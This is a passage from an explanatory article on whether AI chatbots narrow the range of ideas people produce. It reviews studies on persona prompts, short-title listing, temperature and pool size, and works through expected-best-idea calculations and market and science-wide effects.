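With gpt-5.6-sol, the gap between people's first ideas and the model's grew from about 5.6 categories to 10.1. Ten ideas must cover at least three categories, so a score of 4.22 means that most sessions opened with almost the same kind of product. Deng and colleagues say the problem is growing as models advance, but for first ideas their evidence comes from only one model, because Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better than GPT-4o.

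The choice of measure explains part of the conflict with Study 3a. Both newer models produced fewer category combinations than GPT-4o but scored as more diverse on the embedding measure, distance from the center. They may describe the same kinds of product with more varied language or details, but nobody has checked this by reading the ideas.

How the researchers collected ideas probably matters too. Terwiesch and colleagues sampled from lists of 100, whereas the sharpest decline in the other study appeared in first ideas. A model can suggest the same product first in every chat and still write a varied list. Within a session, gpt-5.6-sol added categories almost as fast as GPT-4o did (0.992 per idea). The studies also used different products, and the only model they share is GPT-4o, in different versions. The two results are therefore compatible. Some later models wrote more varied lists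 than the original GPT-4, while at least one recent model gives separate users more similar first suggestions.

### Giving each chat a different starting point

The most effective single instruction is to give each session a different persona, a short description of someone whose perspective the model should take. Earlier advice was to use famous innovators. Deng and colleagues predicted that ordinary people would work better, because texts often mention famous founders together, so their names may lead a model to similar ideas.

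In Study 1, 99 GPT-4o sessions received the personas of fitness entrepreneurs, such as the founders of Peloton and Gymshark. Another 99 received random personas from a public dataset, including a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding and an award-winning ink chemist.

| Condition | Categories in ten first ideas | Combinations in all ideas | New categories per further idea |
|---|---|---|---|
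| Default | 8.71 | 89 | 1.023 |
| Famous entrepreneurs | 12.32 | 164 | 0.985 |
| Ordinary people | 14.05 | 208 | 0.875 |
| Human participants | 14.29 | 208 | 1.020 |

Ordinary personas closed nearly the whole gap with people. They also made each session somewhat narrower, since an ink chemist's ten ideas all come from the same point of view. With gpt-5.6-sol, ordinary personas still produced more combinations than famous ones (198 against 172), but both types raised the score for first ideas from 4.22 to about 13. Giving each session a different persona therefore mattered far more than the type of persona.

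Terwiesch and colleagues tried a wider range of instructions in Study 3b, all with GPT-4o and the student-product task.

| Instructions | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students, without AI | 0.773 |
| Random student personas | 0.757 |
| Solve a problem taken from a student's idea | 0.739 |
| Random design constraints | 0.735 |
| Draft ideas briefly, then revise them to differ | 0.698 |
| Read a random Shakespeare sonnet first | 0.686 |
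| No special instructions | 0.679 |
| Make each idea bolder, twice | 0.575 |

The constraints were requirements such as making the product fold flat to fit in an envelope. They rule out the most obvious products, which may be why they worked much better than an irrelevant sonnet. Asking for bolder ideas backfired because the model kept making products bolder in the same ways, especially by adding scents.

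Stranger instructions did not always widen the range of ideas. A varied set of student personas produced more diverse ideas than a set that included a Mars colonist and a sentient cloud. Among the constraints, extreme but physically possible ones, such as fitting inside a walnut shell, came closest to the student personas' diversity (about 0.76). Impossible ones, such as running on happiness, produced less diverse ideas.

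Personas can also fail to widen the range of ideas. Study 2b included GPT-4's ideas for a circular economy, some of which the original researchers had generated using random personas. In all four comparisons, the ideas were more alike with random personas than with no special prompt. In one, average similarity rose from 0.465 to 0.560. Each pool had only 30 ideas, and the reanalysis does not explain the result, but the result is a good reason to test personas on the task before relying on them.

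Rewording a request has a less certain effect. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling images. The answers' embeddings became much more varied, and the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, and that increase was not statistically significant.

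### Listing short titles first

Personas make sessions differ from one another without making the ideas within a session more varied. To increase variety within a session, Deng and colleagues tested a form of chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to work in steps. In Study 2, GPT-4o first listed ten short titles, which contain few details for it to repeat in later ideas. It revised the titles to be bolder and more different from one another before writing out each idea in a sentence.

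The researchers also had people list ten short ideas and then revise and expand them. The table shows the number of category combinations from 83 people or sessions per condition. The last column comes from a separate test in which the model revised finished ideas it had written one at a time.

| Source | One idea at a time | Short titles, revised, then written out | Finished ideas, then revised |
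|---|---|---|---|
| Default GPT-4o | 85 | 152 | 103 |
| GPT-4o with ordinary personas | 190 | 240 | 203 |
| People | 196 | 184 | Not tested |

With personas and short titles together, the model produced 22% more combinations than unaided people working one idea at a time. Both newer models also exceeded the human score when personas and short titles were used together. This is the strongest evidence that a model's ideas can be as varied as a human group's, at least across these categories.

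Listing all ten ideas briefly before developing any of them seems to help more than revising finished ideas, which gave only about a quarter of the improvement. The gain was much smaller in Study 3b, where a similar prompt raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.698, because the model was already writing lists and there was less room for improvement.

The procedure did not help people; their number of combinations fell slightly. Deng and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of not thinking about a white bear. A simpler explanation may be that the instructions let participants keep an idea that already felt unique and add detail to it. Every final idea had to be at least 75 characters long, so someone who had typed "pickleball" could meet the requirement by describing pickleball. The failure of this exercise does not show that people are unable to revise their ideas for variety.

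### More ideas, or more randomness

A user can also ask a model for far more ideas, because they cost almost nothing. In Study 3c, Terwiesch and colleagues enlarged GPT-4o's pool from 100 ideas to 1,000. The average distance from a student idea to the nearest model idea was still falling at 1,000, but for the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

A larger pool of chatbot ideas therefore comes close to more of the ideas that people have, but some human ideas are still very different from anything in it. The larger size helps a firm that can sort through 1,000 suggestions but does little for a thousand users who each read the first five.

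Raising the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more likely, increases diversity only modestly. GPT-4o's diversity rose from 0.618 at a temperature of 0 to 0.679 at 1. In the fitness task, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 increased the number of combinations only from 89 to 97, and at 2 the output was often too garbled to categorize. Neuroscience News' *AI “Creativity” is More Predictable Than Human Thought*, a summary of the published version of Wenger and Kenett's study, also reports gibberish at high temperatures.

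### Which remedies have people tried?

The improvements from personas, constraints, short titles, pooling and larger numbers were all found in ideas that models generated without people. Terwiesch and colleagues acknowledge that no participants used their methods. A user might ignore a persona's unusual suggestions and pick the familiar one, so making the model's ideas more varied might not widen the range of ideas users produce.

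Meincke recommends starting with human ideas before bringing in AI, and Study 3b offers some support. When GPT-4o had to solve problems that students had identified, the diversity of its ideas rose from 0.679 to 0.739. This support is indirect because the researchers took the problems from existing student ideas, and nobody worked with the model.

The car-feature experiment, the closest test with users, suggests that writing an idea first is not enough to widen the range of ideas if the chatbot then rewrites it. Having participants write the alternatives themselves worked better. Training may also help. In the Bocconi trial, practice in causal reasoning helped whether or not people used ChatGPT.

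A simple way to test personas directly would be to give every participant the same chat window, add a different hidden persona to each person's chatbot, and compare the results with those from an ordinary chatbot. Assigning hidden personas would also keep users from choosing the same one, which could otherwise happen because they cannot see one another's sessions. A persona widens the pool only if it leads to ideas that other sessions do not reach. If an article recommended the ink chemist persona and thousands of readers copied the prompt, they would all start from the same place again.

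## Does a narrower pool matter if its ideas are better?

A narrower pool can still be better, because a firm that collects a hundred ideas usually develops only a few. Losing variety then hurts the firm only if it also loses ideas that would have been among the best. For a whole market or a scientific field, the harm can be greater, since many people may end up working on the same few ideas.

### The best idea out of a hundred

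Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) argue in *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea* that most organizations would rather have one outstanding idea and 99 bad ones than a hundred decent ones. A factory that made 99 bad products for every outstanding one would go bankrupt, but a firm can drop bad ideas at little cost.

They treat each idea as a random draw from a range of possible qualities. The expected quality of the best idea then depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and their spread, meaning how much quality varies from idea to idea. If quality follows a bell curve and the draws are independent,

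expected best = mean + standard deviation × factor

The factor grows with the number of independent ideas. It is about 1.54 for 10 ideas, 2.04 for 30 and 2.51 for 100.

In the student-product study, average purchase intent was 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for the ideas GPT-4 wrote without being given examples. Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points for both sets of ideas. In the table, near-duplicates count as a single draw, so a hundred AI ideas may be worth only 10 or 30 independent ones.

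| Pool of 100 ideas | Independent ideas | Expected best |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 100 | 65.5 |
| AI, heavy repetition | 10 | 61.8 |
| AI, moderate repetition | 30 | 66.8 |
| AI, no repetition | 100 | 71.5 |

With about 22 independent ideas, the AI pool's expected best idea would match that of the students' pool, so the AI pool could contain a lot of repetition before its better average stopped making up for it. This threshold depends on the assumed standard deviation. If that were 5 points, even 10 independent AI ideas would have a slightly better expected best than 100 student ideas (about 54 against 53).

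Counting near-duplicates as one draw is a simplification. Girotra and colleagues justify it on the grounds that ideas addressing similar needs or offering similar solutions are likely to be similar in quality. But one charging lamp can be better than another, so the table probably understates the AI pool a little.

Ideas in a pool can also be similar in content but vary widely in quality. Ten ideas for desk organizers might include a brilliant one and several useless ones. Researchers therefore need to measure the spread of quality directly instead of inferring it from a diversity score.

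### Where the highest-rated products came from

In Study 1a, Terwiesch and colleagues had raters judge 400 product ideas on a five-option scale from "definitely would not purchase" to "definitely would purchase". Quality varied about as much within GPT-4's two pools as within the students' pool, even though GPT-4's ideas were much more alike in content.

GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas, and students produced the other five, although they had supplied half of the 400 ideas. Of GPT-4's 35, 20 came from the pool it wrote after seeing successful examples and 15 from the pool it wrote without them. Ideas in the pool written with examples had an average purchase intent of 49.3%.

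A modest lead in the average has a large effect at the top, so it could explain most of that seven-to-one ratio without any special talent for outstanding ideas. If scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, the three averages alone would put about 32 GPT-4 ideas and eight student ideas in the top 40. The actual split was only somewhat more lopsided.

In this study, the narrower pool contained more of the best-rated ideas. But the count of 35 doesn't measure how many different products they were. If ten were versions of the same desk organizer, a firm would have fewer than 35 distinct products to choose from.

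The researchers also checked what GPT-4 had missed. Purchase intent was about 2.9 percentage points lower for each extra 0.1 of cosine distance between a student's idea and the nearest GPT-4 idea. Students and GPT-4 had equal numbers of ideas that were above the median on both purchase intent and novelty. Most of what GPT-4 missed was therefore unusual but not very appealing. This is reassuring for a firm that wants a safe product, but less so for one looking for a breakthrough, because an unexplored area with a low average could still contain one excellent idea.

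### A contest where people had the most novel ideas

*The Crowdless Future?* (Boussioux, Lane and colleagues, 2024) compared an online crowd's business ideas from a circular-economy contest with ideas that GPT-4 wrote from the researchers' prompts. The crowd's ideas were more novel, both on average and among the most novel solutions. The GPT-4 ideas scored higher for financial and environmental value and for overall quality. Terwiesch and colleagues later reanalyzed the contest's entries for diversity.

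In a 2023 working paper by Boussioux and colleagues, 300 evaluators each rated 13 solutions from a pool of 54 by people and 180 by GPT-4. The paper's "value" score is the average of the ratings for environmental and financial benefit.

| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Average novelty (standard deviation) | 3.51 (0.51) | 3.39 (0.37) |
| Average value (standard deviation) | 3.35 (0.34) | 3.52 (0.23) |

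GPT-4's solutions were 7.4 percentage points less likely than people's to get the highest novelty rating. Their average value rating was better, but they were no more likely to get the highest value rating, perhaps because their spread was smaller. With 100 independent ideas from each source, the formula gives an expected best value of 4.20 for people and 4.10 for GPT-4.

That calculation probably overstates how good the crowd's best solution would be, because the formula assumes that quality spreads equally above and below the average. The crowd's value scores had a heavier lower tail, so some of the extra spread came from poor solutions, which do not improve the best one.

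The results of the contest and Study 1a are compatible. In Study 1a, the spread of quality was about the same for both sources, so the source with the better average also had better top ideas. In the contest, GPT-4's spread was smaller, and its advantage disappeared among the top solutions. The contest's most novel solutions are also not necessarily its best businesses, since an idea may be missing from the market because nobody would pay for it.

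Each GPT-4 solution cost about four cents, while each contestant received $10, so a firm could afford far more ideas from GPT-4 than from people. But extra ideas raise the expected quality of the best one only if they differ from the earlier ones. The prompting methods already described could help make them differ.

### Do early ratings predict success?

All these comparisons rely on people's reactions to short descriptions. The best evidence that such reactions predict sales comes from Quirky, a company that developed household products from ideas submitted by the public. In *The Importance of the Raw Idea in Innovation*, Kornish and Ulrich compared consumers' ratings of the original ideas with later sales. An idea rated one standard deviation higher had a sales rate about 50% higher. Consumers predicted sales better than experts did, and 20 consumers were enough for a reliable prediction.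 Study 1a also had about 20 consumers per idea, so its ratings deserve some weight.

But the Quirky study covers only products that reached the market. According to Bettencourt's summary, *Does the Raw Idea in Innovation Really Matter?* (2017), the study included 160 products, and Quirky received over 100 ideas a week and developed only the best. The study therefore cannot show whether consumers would have seen the value of a strange but excellent idea that Quirky turned down.

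Early ratings can also depend on things other than an idea's quality. Kornish and Jones (2021), in *Raw Ideas in the Fuzzy Front End*, found that people rate ideas higher when the descriptions are longer. GPT-4's lead in Study 1a, however, remained after an adjustment for word count. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), scientists who assessed AI-generated research ideas discounted novelty and preferred ideas that resembled their own. Raters with these biases, like the merchandise rubric in the Bocconi trial, could make a narrow pool look better than it is.

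The most direct test is to carry the ideas out. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) randomly assigned 43 researchers to work on ideas about language models that came either from experts or from an AI system based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each project took an average of 103 hours. Reviewers who did not know where the ideas came from scored the results from 1 to 10.

| Overall score | Before the work | After the work |
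|---|---|---|
| Experts' ideas (19) | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI ideas (24) | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead and ended up behind, but the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. For most measures, an idea's early score was only weakly correlated with its later one. Current models are much stronger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the drop may be a different size for them. The weak correlation is a more general reason to be cautious about early scores, although research projects are probably harder to judge in advance than a $50 product.

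### Variety is worth less if nobody can spot the best idea

Girotra and colleagues count the ability to recognize good ideas as a fourth factor, alongside number, average and spread. In their experiment, 44 students thought of products in groups of four. Each student worked once in a group throughout and once alone for ten minutes before joining a group. Starting alone produced more than twice as many ideas, with an average business value of 4.79 out of 10. The five best averaged 6.03, but the five that the groups picked as their best averaged only 4.63, about the same as if they had chosen at random.

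To include this factor, multiply the spread term in the formula by r, the correlation between the ratings used to choose an idea and its true quality:

expected quality of the chosen idea = mean + r × standard deviation × factor

With perfect judgement (r = 1), the 100 student ideas beat an AI pool worth 10 independent ideas by 65.5 to 61.8. But the groups' rankings of their own ideas correlated with independent ratings at below 0.2, and at r = 0.2 the AI pool wins by 49.5 to 45.4. The students' variety outweighs the AI pool's higher average quality only if r is above about 0.62. A firm that has poor judgement and must choose a single idea should therefore care more about average quality than about variety.

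The conclusion changes if the firm doesn't know which product will work but can try several and see what sells, because variety can then raise the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose it launches three unrelated products, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If it instead launches three versions of a better idea that has a 30% chance, and all three succeed or fail together, the chance stays at 30%.

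### Everyone can gain while the field loses

Surveys of purchase intent measure interest in one product at a time, as if no other company were selling it. Suppose half of all students would buy a charging lamp, and 40% would buy each of ten other products. A company deciding alone should choose the lamp. But if ten companies use the same chatbot, all launch the lamp, and each student buys only one, the companies sell to an average of 5% of students each. If they had launched the ten other products instead, each company could have sold to 40% of students, and students would have had more of their needs met.

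Deng and colleagues call this a "tragedy of the commons", in which each user benefits from a chatbot but the market offers less variety. They add that later development can improve a company's existing ideas but cannot add variety that was missing at the start. No single company has much reason to prevent this, because it would pay to search for more varied ideas while its competitors and customers shared the benefit.

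Science may show a similar pattern. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, analyzed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations and led their first project 1.37 years earlier. AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics than other papers, measured by embedding samples of papers and taking the distance from each sample's center to its furthest paper.

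Papers that cited the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite one another. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that scientists crowd around popular problems without building on each other's work.

The researchers acknowledge that their observational study cannot fully establish cause and effect. Scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may already prefer popular topics. AI papers were only 0.75% of the total, so a smaller range among them does not show that science as a whole covers fewer topics. AI papers could even widen the overall range if their topics are far from those of other papers. Most of the AI in these papers was older machine learning for tasks such as classifying images, so the results are weak evidence about chatbots.

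Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated in areas with plenty of data, which suggests that a tool's effect on the range of research depends on what it makes easier. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, supplied data where there had been none. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures, but early drug development has not yet made the same shift.

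*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) found that papers involving AI were more novel overall, but those that used AI only as a tool scored low on one of the two novelty measures. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models in which moderately capable AI draws scientists toward familiar topics, while more capable AI makes it worthwhile to explore new ones. If those models are right, a pattern seen with older tools may not continue with the systems of 2026.

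### When narrowing does no harm

Narrowing is harmless when a task has a known good answer. If a hundred pharmacists ask how to store a vaccine, they should all get the same instructions, and any variation would be a mistake. The same applies to the settled parts of an innovation task, such as the safety rules for a phone charger.

A narrower pool also does little harm when people don't compete and each needs only one good idea. If two people in different cities give their mothers the same birthday present, neither mother is worse off. In science, some overlap is useful because it lets researchers check one another's results. Hao and colleagues accept that a narrower focus may speed up replication and lead to practical solutions sooner.

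The question is hardest to answer when an idea is good but nobody knows whether it is the best. In the compressed-air contest that Shah and colleagues analyzed, the catapult went much farther than the more conventional devices. If a chatbot had helped every team build a better jet or turbine, the average distance might have increased, but the winning catapult might never have been built.
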